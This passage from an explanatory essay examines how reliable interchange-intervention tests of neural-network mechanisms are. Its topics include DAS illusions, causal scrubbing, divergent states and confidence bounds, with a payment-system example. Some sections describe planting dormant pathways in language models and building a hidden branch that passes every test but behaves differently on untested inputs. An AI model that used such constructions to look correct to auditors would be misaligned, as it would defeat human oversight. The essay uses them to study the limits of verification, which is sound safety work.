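The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map could not distinguish between the algorithms. However, this was an easy case for linear maps because training had placed each variable in its own block of neurons, where a linear map is almost certain to find it.

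A network that trains without such guidance may store some variables in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found this in recurrent networks, and others that found that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a linear map fails to find a variable, the variable may be absent or stored in a form that the map cannot express. A more flexible map might find it, but could also produce structure that isn't in the network, and there is no agreed principle for choosing how flexible the map should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

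### An illusion that needs only a linear map

Linear maps have a problem of their own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3.

The network therefore returns its input. The first unit stores x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x from input to output.

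If the base input is 3 and the source input is 7, the hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Copying the third unit from the source changes the base state to (3, 0, 7), and the output is 7, as expected. Suppose we instead swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and the swap spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The new state is (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

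So this direction also has an IIA of 100 per cent for "the network copies its input", although one of its two units does not affect the output and the other normally does not vary. The swap turns variation in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one. The DAS objective therefore does not favour the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, in the MLP in layer 8. According to the earlier circuit analysis, this MLP plays no significant part in the task. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a layer have no effect on its output, so a disconnected component could lie in many of them. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers. Each swap reversed the order of the two names, which should reverse the model's answer. In the table,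 a drop of 100 per cent means the swap eliminated the model's average preference for the correct name.

| What the researchers swapped | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

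One direction within a layer has a much larger effect than the whole layer, which is suspicious. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. That removal shouldn't matter if the direction carries the signal. A comparable removal in the residual stream left the drop at 127.5 per cent.

The last column shows that the illusory direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, so a reviewer who demanded a high IIA would have rejected it anyway. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often share a task, and three components with this much influence would be enough to change the answer. In GPT-2, then, the illusion casts more doubt on claims about which components contribute to a behaviour than on a score near 100 per cent. The toy network shows that even a perfect score can be illusory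 in principle.

The illusion also matters for model editing. Other researchers had noticed that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact the model states, even if the layer doesn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is nearly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway. Being able to control a behaviour from some location is therefore weak evidence that the model normally produces it there.

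*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It also argues that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy network shows why the definition is hard to settle. Suppose we describe its hidden state by the supposedly illusory direction, the direction perpendicular to it within the first two units, and the third unit. On the input 3, these contribute 3, −3 and 3 to the output. The first two cancel, and replacing the first with 7 gives 7 − 3 + 3 = 7. In this description, all three channels are active and the swap changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. For real models, they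 think it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of channels that cancel exactly, and they point out that a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

I find that persuasive for GPT-2, though it is plausible rather than proven. The removal test is useful even if the dispute stays open. If Wu and colleagues are right, the test will sometimes reject a good explanation, so a failure is a reason to examine the direction more closely but doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

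### Several algorithms for one network

Even a linear map with no disconnected part can support incompatible descriptions. For example, a network might add three numbers in a single step, with hidden state (x, y, z) and output x + y + z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, and another is that it first computes y + z.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 10). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which measures x + y, tests the first hypothesis. That sum is 3 in the base and 9 in the source, so the swap adds 3 to each of the first two units. The state becomes (4, 5, 3) and the output 12, which matches the algorithm's 9 + 3. Swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 tests the second hypothesis. The sum y + z is 5 in the base and 15 in the source, so the state becomes (1, 7, 8) and the output 16, which matches 1 + 15. Both hypotheses pass for every pair of inputs,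 using one-dimensional linear maps. But they contradict each other about the order in which the network adds, and the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

This ambiguity is widespread. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. This is harmless for addition, since either description predicts the effects of its own swaps. But a reviewer who wants to identify the one algorithm a model runs may not be able to do so with interchange tests.

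Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without specifying what the algorithm is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, producing variants that should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether, up to a linear transformation, a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The resulting congruity score is 1 if the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 if they are always distinguishable.

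They calibrated it on transformers built to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of their six handwritten algorithms sort the list, and two count its elements. Congruity was high for models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. According to earlier circuit studies, GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the name task differently. On that task, congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

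That makes congruity a promising way to distinguish algorithms with identical outputs. It is less useful for approving a model, because the reviewer would need a reference model already known to run the intended algorithm and would need to know which parts of both models are irrelevant to the task. Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuit analyses, which exist for very few behaviours. They also found that two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and they can only guess why.

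### Baselines, new values and penalties for complexity

Besides requiring the map to be linear, the simplest control is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the real model, the score is not evidence of what the model has learned. This control would rule out the perfect Pythia scores as evidence. However, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't reliably measure what the model learned. For the two smallest Pythia models, the non-linear map did worse after full training than before it, so the difference would be negative. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training may have squeezed these models' states into fewer directions, making information harder for the map to extract. An untrained baseline also can't show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with And-Or and And-Or-And, both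 networks had learned the task, and the wrong algorithm still got a near-perfect score with the flexible map.

Another control tests the map on values absent from its training. In the main name experiments, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even a complex non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map kept its perfect score and the linear map's score stayed reasonably high. The non-linear map had probably learned about particular names in the untrained model, while in the trained one it could use something that applies to names in general. This is the best evidence in the paper that a high score with a non-linear map can still reflect the model.

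Testing on new values does not always expose a bad map, though. The objects in the matching task are random lists of numbers, so nearly every test example contains values that were not in the map's training data. Flexible maps still scored above 80 per cent on untrained networks. The rule for whether two lists are equal is the same for any numbers, so a map that learns it will generalise whether or not the network has learned it.

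Researchers can also penalise the map for its complexity. The same problem arose with probing, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a quantity itself. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, while others plotted its accuracy against its complexity or counted the information needed to describe it. Researchers could use any of these measures on alignment maps, and the Pythia results suggest that the measures would reflect real changes in the model. A map with eight layers fitted the largest model at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The map needed for a perfect score therefore became simpler as the model learned the task.

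It is hard to decide how much extra complexity in the mapping a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about probes never settled this. A developer could publish accuracy scores for maps of increasing complexity, starting with linear ones, so that a reviewer could at least see whether a high score depends on the most complex map. The scores would not show at what level of complexity the mapping starts to create the structure it is meant to detect in the model.

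### What a reviewer needs to know about the map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a philosophical account of computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. On this view, an explanation should identify what makes a difference to an outcome, show what would happen if things were different, and give some degree of control. A lookup table shows what would happen only for swaps that its builder has already worked out. If running an algorithm means supporting such predictions, the natural test is whether the map predicts the effects of new interventions, and claiming that a model runs the algorithm includes claiming that the map generalises.

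This standard rules out memorised maps, but not every misleading one. A map that has learned the task's rule can predict the results of new swaps on an untrained network, and rival algorithms can make correct predictions about the three-number adder. Correct predictions are necessary, but the reviewer also needs to know where the predictive power comes from.

Suppose the developers of the payment system report an IIA of 97 per cent for the variable "authorised". If the map is a single linear direction, the payment system itself has to do most of the computation behind that score. If the map is an eight-layer network trained on a million labelled swaps, it may have learned the authorisation rule from the labels, and it could get the same score on a system that ignores authorisation. The reviewer should first ask for the type and size of the map, and then for the score of the same type of map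 on an untrained copy of the system.

The reviewer also needs to know how the test swaps differed from the training swaps. Using separate requests is not enough if the same customers, currencies and phrases appear in both sets. A comparison with an untrained copy is also not enough unless someone has tested a plausible alternative algorithm, such as one that approves whatever looks routine. For a linear direction inside an MLP, the developers should report how much of the effect remains after they remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output.

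Developers should fix these choices before training starts. Otherwise they can try several hundred combinations of layer, map size and random start, and report only the best score. The reviewer then cannot tell whether the model uses the variable or the score was due to chance.

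## Which inputs and interventions does a score speak for?

A developer who has fixed the alignment map can still change the score by choosing different inputs and swaps. The first AND network, in which each hidden unit depends slightly on the other input, had an IIA of 81.25 per cent. In the table below, only the inputs and swaps vary, while the network, the algorithm and the map stay the same.

| Inputs and swaps in the test | IIA |
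|---|---|
| All four inputs equally common, one variable swapped at a time | 81.25% |
| p and q each True one time in ten, one variable swapped at a time | 99.01% |
| p and q always equal, one variable swapped at a time | 100% |
| All four inputs equally common, both variables copied from one source | 100% |
| Only one-variable swaps between different inputs where the algorithm answers True | 0% |

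The network fails only when a swap combines a True p from one run with a True q from another. Suppose each is True with probability t, independently of the other. When we swap the first variable, the probability that the source has a True p and the base has a True q is t². The network passes such a test only if both runs have the input (True, True), which has probability t⁴. The failure rate is therefore t² − t⁴, and it is the same when we swap the second variable. That is 18.75 per cent when t is 0.5, but under 1 per cent when t is 0.1. If p and q are always equal, a swap can combine a True p with a True q only when both runs have the input (True, True), so the network never fails. Copying both variables from one source recreates the source's hidden state, so the network gives its ordinary answer for that source.

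All five figures are correct. Each is an average over two distributions. The input distribution is the population from which the base and source inputs come, and the intervention distribution is the rule for choosing what to change and to what values. In the general definition of approximate abstraction by Geiger and colleagues, the analyst chooses a probability distribution over interventions, a measure of how far apart two results are, and a statistic, such as the mean, that turns those distances into one number. A reviewer who is given the number but not these choices can't tell which row of the table it resembles.

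Researchers also often drop the inputs that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues do so to separate failures of the interpretation from failures at the task, and the study of months and weekdays did the same. This makes sense for learning how a model does something it can do. But the score then describes only the model's correct answers, and users don't know in advance which answers will be correct. If a payment system wrongly approves a request, a test restricted to correct decisions gives no evidence about how the system reached that decision.

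### Copied values and chosen values

Whether a false description passes can depend on how many variables are changed at once. Suppose a network checks whether a number lies between 5 and 10 by making the same check in five places and following the majority. A false high-level model also has five parts, but two check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The model answers "Yes" if at least four parts agree. The alignment map pairs each place in the network with one part of the model.

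Swapping a single part never reveals the difference between the network and the false model. The network's other four checks still form the majority, and the false model's answer doesn't change either. Swapping both "at least 5" parts together does reveal it when the base is 3 and the source is 12. Both parts become true in the false model, and the two "at most 10" parts are already true, so the answer is "Yes". The network still answers "No", because neither 3 nor 12 is between 5 and 10 and all five checks stay false.

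An interchange intervention can only set a variable to a value that some tested input produces, but the formal theory also covers hard interventions, which fix a variable at any chosen constant. For an exact abstraction, two procedures must agree on every variable, for every intervention in a stated set. The first is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate its state into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. IIA compares only the outputs, so an algorithm can include steps that the network doesn't perform and still score 100 per cent, as long as those steps never affect the answer.

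Interventions that copy internal values from other runs test only the values that the tested inputs produce. The wrong threshold in the simulated-systems study mattered only at a value outside that set. If a customer's request produced such a value, the description would be wrong, and the test would have given no warning.

Setting arbitrary values covers that case, but a language model's state at one word position has thousands of dimensions, so no test covers more than a tiny part of the possible values, and most of them correspond to no input. If the network departs from the algorithm in such a state, the mismatch may be irrelevant to its behaviour in use. Agreement in such a state may also come from mechanisms that real inputs never activate. Neither kind of intervention on mapped variables tests how the unmapped parts respond to new inputs.

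### Two features that always agree

A harder problem arises when two features of the input are always equal in testing. A payment system, for example, might have two inputs: x1 is 1 if the request comes from a registered device, and x2 is 1 if the account holder has authorised it. x3 copies x1, and x4 copies x2. The output x5 copies x3, and 1 means "approve". The system therefore approves every request from a registered device and no others, and x4 has no effect on the output.

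The high-level model is a causal chain in which y2 copies y1 and y3 copies y2. The alignment map pairs y1 with x2, y2 with x3, and y3 with x5. In this model, authorisation causes approval. In the test requests, a payment is authorised exactly when it comes from a registered device, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). For each input, we can leave the middle variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes six tests.

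| Input (x1, x2) | Middle variable | Network (x2, x3, x5) | Algorithm (y1, y2, y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Unchanged | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Unchanged | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The description passes all six, even though the test compares every variable in the chain and tries every value of the middle one. If a thief later uses a stolen registered device, the input is (1, 0). The algorithm predicts (0, 0, 0), a refusal, because there is no authorisation, but the network produces (0, 1, 1) and approves the payment.

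One reply is that this is not a problem, because the two models agree completely on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and an explanation need only cover the inputs it is about. Many trained networks use mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and it would be undesirable to rule out every explanation of typical behaviour because of those failures. On this view, the explanation should state its condition, as in "authorisation causes approval, provided that x1 = x2".

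The answer to this objection is that the condition makes the predictions correct but not the explanation. Even on (1, 1), the system approves because of the device. People study mechanisms to predict what happens on inputs they haven't tried. Someone who knows that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output for any pair of numbers, but a description that names the wrong cause doesn't allow this.

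This answer seems right about explanation, but the proposal is still useful to a reviewer. If the condition were written down, the bank could check each request and stop relying on the description whenever x1 and x2 differed. Someone has to notice the condition first, though. A tester who has never thought about devices won't state it, and adding requests in which the two features differ requires the same insight.

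A more general argument covers features that nobody has thought of. For any network and any finite set of tested inputs on which a description passes every test, we can build a second network that contains the first, plus a branch that checks whether the input is in the tested set. The branch adds 1 to the output if the input is not in the set, and otherwise does nothing. Because the branch reads the original input and lies outside the alignment map, it stays inactive in every swap between tested inputs. The second network therefore gets the same scores as the first but gives a different answer on every untested input.

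The branch could use a rule that happens to separate the tested inputs from the rest, such as the presence of a phrase that none of them contains. This rule is much simpler than a list of all the test inputs, which no one expects training to produce. No finite set of observations fixes a function everywhere else, so extending the result to new inputs requires an assumption about which networks are plausible, and the swaps cannot supply it.

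### Causal scrubbing

Testers can get more out of a fixed dataset by also varying the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the non-profit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does this systematically. The hypothesis determines which internal states should be interchangeable, and the procedure replaces as many of them as it can.

One of Redwood's examples has three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D computes whether either check succeeded. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. Suppose the network is processing (5, 6, 7). We may replace A's state with its state on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. We may not take B's state from that input, because 0 does not exceed 3, but we may take it from (1, 9, 2), because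 9 does. C's state can come from any input in the dataset.

The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the relevant variable, then repeats the process for whatever feeds into that part. For the unimportant parts, it replaces their states with those from a random input. It then compares the network's average performance before and after these replacements. If the hypothesis is correct, performance should not change.

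Redwood prefers resampling, which replaces a component's state with its state on another input, to the common practice of setting the component to zero or to its average. The hypothesis is that the component carries no relevant information about the current input, but later parts of the network may still depend on it having a typical value. Zero may be far from typical, and an average removes the normal variation. Resampling keeps the values typical and their variation normal, and breaks only the link with the current input.

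Causal scrubbing differs from an IIA test in what it predicts. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable in the high-level model, and the network passes if its output changes to match. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that leave the high-level model's variables unchanged, so the prediction is always that performance stays the same. It also replaces the unmapped parts of the network, which an ordinary interchange intervention leaves at their base values.

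That second difference helps with the payment puzzle. In causal scrubbing, each arrow in the algorithm needs a matching connection in the network. Layers usually connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, so suppose there is a connection from x2 to x3 with a weight of zero. In the false description, x1 is irrelevant, so the procedure takes x1 from a random request. Half the time this value is wrong and x3 copies it, so the system's accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. In effect, the procedure builds the missing input (1, 0) from pieces of the two available inputs. This works only if the tester can vary the two features separately, which may be impossible if both depend on the same words in the request.

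The result also depends on using accuracy as the metric. The average output is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, because the wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel. IIA avoids this cancellation, since it compares the two outputs in each case before averaging. A hypothesis can also pass scrubbing by claiming very little. If it states that every part matters and so does all the information in it, no replacement is allowed and performance cannot change. IIA has no such loophole, but it does not test the claim that the remaining parts are irrelevant.

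Resampling still draws only on the dataset, so if no request in the dataset contains the secret approval phrase, scrubbing will not activate the branch that responds to that phrase.

### States that no input produces

A swap can combine parts of two ordinary runs into a state that no input produces, as happened in the AND network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and that one input produces the state (r, 0) and another (0, r). If we copy the first coordinate of the first state into the second, we get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the disc. The same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the swapped directions, if we try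 enough pairs.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models for three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price-check task. With each method, they found that the altered states differed more from natural states than samples of natural states differed from each other. They call this divergence and stress that it does not by itself make a result wrong.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the unusual part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the rest of the network receives the same signal. If later layers use only the sign of a quantity, an unusual size also makes no difference. But other divergence activates hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output under an intervention.

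In one of their examples, a network chooses class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. The third unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the third unit is zero on all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, the other two are zero, and the network chooses A. The intervention has the expected effect, but only through a unit that contributes nothing when the network chooses A on natural states.

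Interventions can also have effects that the test does not show. When Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to this network, the altered state still gives A when the signal is below 0.75, but gives C above that. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 would give C. A tester who tried only signals below 0.75 would miss this effect.

As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. On the price-check task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On a synthetic task, maps trained with the penalty also worked better on classes that were not in the training data. They warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is smaller, and they have no general method for distinguishing harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

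*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests how often this distinction matters. The researchers planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

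DAS found and used the planted pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through a pathway that no benchmark prompt activates. On the agreement task, the share was 7 per cent or less in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but reached 76 per cent in the largest model. DAS used the fourth kind in only 6 to 25 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task. In that kind, each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

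Rejecting swaps that land far from any natural state did not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. Their detector forces each neuron there back into the range it has on natural inputs and measures how much of the decision disappears. This separated planted-pathway successes from genuine ones well for the first three kinds of pathway, but unreliably for the fourth. On GPT-2, they also penalised unnatural activity in the later layers during DAS training. The share of pronoun successes that relied on the first three kinds of pathway fell from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell by only 6 to 11 percentage points.

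The researchers planted the shortcuts in these experiments, so the results show what DAS can do when a shortcut exists. In unmodified models, the detector found a suspicious dependence in at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions. It found more when the researchers barred DAS from the direction it would normally use. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task then looked suspicious, though nothing confirms that they used a wrong mechanism. The low figures for standard interventions are reassuring about pathways that push individual neurons out of range, but they provide almost no evidence about abnormal combinations of normal values, because the same detector caught at most 2.6 per cent of such cases when the researchers planted them.

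The importance of divergence depends on the claim a reviewer is checking. A success through a dormant pathway is misleading evidence that the payment system normally decides by authorisation. But if the reviewer wants to know whether anything else inside the system could cause an approval, finding that pathway is useful, and a test limited to natural states might have missed it.

### Finding the inputs on which a description works

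An intermediate IIA might mean that a description is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases by sorting inputs into buckets. They build a graph whose points are inputs, connecting two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected. Each group becomes a bucket, and the remaining inputs go into a final bucket. They also train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

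Their simplest test uses GPT-2 small, which they trained to evaluate the logical formula "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each term is a comparison between two symbols in the prompt. The trained network was right 99.7 per cent of the time. They began with a deliberately crude high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a location shortly before the end of the prompt where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

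The graph split the inputs into two groups. In one, "o1 and o2" was false, so the answer was the value of o3. In the other, "o1 and o2" was true, so the answer was true whatever o3 was. Swaps usually succeeded within each group and failed between them. The location apparently held o3, not the whole answer as the test had indicated.

A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the location holds only o3, and each of the three terms is true half the time, independently of the others. After a swap, the network combines the source's o3 with the base's "o1 and o2", while the crude model predicts the source's full answer. They disagree only if the source's o3 is false and exactly one of the two inputs has "o1 and o2" true. The first condition has probability 1/2 and the second 3/8, so the expected IIA is 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81. That is close to the observed 0.78, even though the location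 in this calculation holds neither o1 nor o2.

Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated out o1 as well. The result matched the formula as written but not the alternative "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which gives the same answers.

They also applied the method to two existing models. In the first experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, processed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which IIA was 98 per cent.

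The second experiment searched Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The alignment map was supposed to change the language without changing other facts, such as the country. Its IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3 per cent. Bucketing separated the cities into an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent, and a remainder with a very low score.

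The 98 per cent for the cities is much weaker evidence than the 98 per cent for the statements. If both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that the answer will still be "English" after the swap, so a map that had no effect would pass. Each of the first three statements has a different answer from the last, so a swap between one of them and the last has to change the output in the right way. A high score within a bucket is informative only if the bucket contains pairs for which the high-level model predicts a change.

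The search chooses each bucket because swaps within it succeed, so selection alone guarantees a high IIA on those same inputs. The score to report is the IIA on new inputs that the classifier assigns to the bucket. With that score, the classifier can serve as the written condition needed in the payment puzzle, and the bank could treat the description as not applying to any request outside the bucket.

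The method can find a boundary only if the tested inputs lie on both sides of it. In the payment puzzle, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are interchangeable under the false description, so they form a single bucket with a perfect score. A classifier trained on that bucket has no examples of failure to learn from, so it would treat the request from the stolen device like any other.

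## How much can a finite number of tests certify?

Because testers run only a sample of the possible swaps, a published IIA is an estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers typically report IIA without a margin of error. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), most work on circuit discovery, the search for the components that produce a behaviour, also reports results without one.

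### The margin of error

Suppose a test counts as 1 if the network and the high-level model agree and as 0 if they don't. Let F be the true IIA and F̂ the average over n independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by more than a margin ε:

P(|F̂ − F| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n:

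n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²) = 3.689 / (2ε²).

A margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) takes 18,445 tests, a margin of five points takes 738, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes more than 1.8 million. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so a sample large enough for a toy network is also large enough for a language model.

The study of months and weekdays in Llama tested its maps on 512 held-out pairs, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of six points. The margin is this wide because the inequality has to hold for any kind of score. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results narrows it to about two points when the score is near 96 per cent. Even so, a difference of a point or two between layers in such a study could easily be due to chance.

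Both calculations assume independent tests. From 100 prompts, a tester can form 9,900 ordered pairs of different prompts, but one unusual prompt appears in 198 of them. These pairs carry much less information than 9,900 independently drawn pairs, so a tester who puts n = 9,900 into the formula reports too small a margin. The simplest solution is to draw two new prompts for every test.

### When no test fails

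A safety reviewer will often look at a test with no failures at all. If the true disagreement rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. We can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So 300 tests without a failure support the claim that the disagreement rate is at most 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug safety for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, and warns that the drug may still cause them. The rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the number of tests in the subgroup. If only 30 of the 3,000 tests on the payment system involve foreign accounts, the limit for foreign accounts is about 10 per cent.

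Limiting disagreement to 0.1 per cent does not limit bad outputs in use to 0.1 per cent. Swaps can produce internal states that ordinary inputs don't, as Grant and colleagues showed, so some disagreements will never affect a customer. And if the high-level model itself approves forged authorisations, a network that agrees with it will approve them too.

The two rates can differ by almost 100 percentage points. With 1,000 possible inputs there are a million ordered pairs, of which only 1,000 pair an input with itself. A contrived network that failed on exactly those pairs would have an IIA of 99.9 per cent but give the wrong answer on every input when run without intervention. Developers should therefore measure the accuracy of the unmodified network separately, with its own sample and margin.

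### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee turns calculations like these into a procedure, Certified Interventional Fidelity. The tester first declares an input distribution, an intervention distribution and a score between 0 and 1. The certificate is a claim about the average score over those distributions, such as "IIA is at least 0.90, with 95 per cent confidence". Changing either distribution changes the claim, so it requires a new certificate.

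The procedure lets testers check results as they arrive. An ordinary 95 per cent interval holds only if the tester fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who looks after every 100 tests and stops as soon as the score is high enough is more likely to get a good result by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible stopping points. The n-th test gets a share of 6 × 0.05/(π²n²), and because these shares add up to 5 per cent, the intervals hold at every n simultaneously. The correction widens the margin after 5,000 tests from 1.9 points to 4.6, and raises the number of tests needed for a margin of one point from 18,445 to about 139,000.

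A second method needs far fewer tests when the results are consistent. It tests whether the disagreement rate could be 10 per cent by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets on agreement at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 10 per cent. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the rate is 10 per cent or more, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 per cent, however long the game lasts. If the gambler does reach $20, the tester therefore has grounds to reject 10 per cent and every higher rate.

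With no disagreements, the gambler needs 62 agreements to reach $20. Asiaee found a similar number in practice, where comparing a network with an unaltered copy of itself took 64 tests to certify an IIA of 0.90. The simpler method, whose margin ignores how consistent the results are, took 889. But 0.90 is a low standard for a safety claim. With the same maximum bet and no disagreements, certifying 0.99 takes about 600 tests, and certifying 0.999 takes about 6,000.

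Testers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of source inputs under the declared distribution are foreign payments, and that swaps from them fail half the time while all others succeed. The true disagreement rate is then 0.5 per cent. If the tester draws 70 per cent of the sources from the declared distribution and 30 per cent from foreign payments, foreign payments make up 30.7 per cent of the tests, and about 15 per cent of all tests fail. To correct for the oversampling, the tester gives each foreign-payment test a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, and every other test a weight of 0.99/0.693, or about 1.43. The weighted failure rate is again 0.5 per cent on average, so the certificate still applies to the declared distribution even though the tester sees many more failures. The tester may use all earlier results to decide where to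 sample next, provided they decide before seeing the next result.

### What the certificates cost in practice

Asiaee's first experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The high-level models were smaller versions of the network, not algorithms a person could write down. Each reduced the second hidden layer by keeping or merging units, from 512 to 256 in the cases below. The tests replaced each remaining coordinate, with a fixed probability, by its value for another image and compared the two networks' answers.

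| How the smaller network was made | IIA, 10% of coordinates swapped | IIA, 50% swapped | Tests to certify 0.90 at 10%, betting | Tests to certify 0.90 at 10%, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.990 | 0.689 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merge units with a learned formula | 0.984 | 0.559 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 | 249 | 3,549 |

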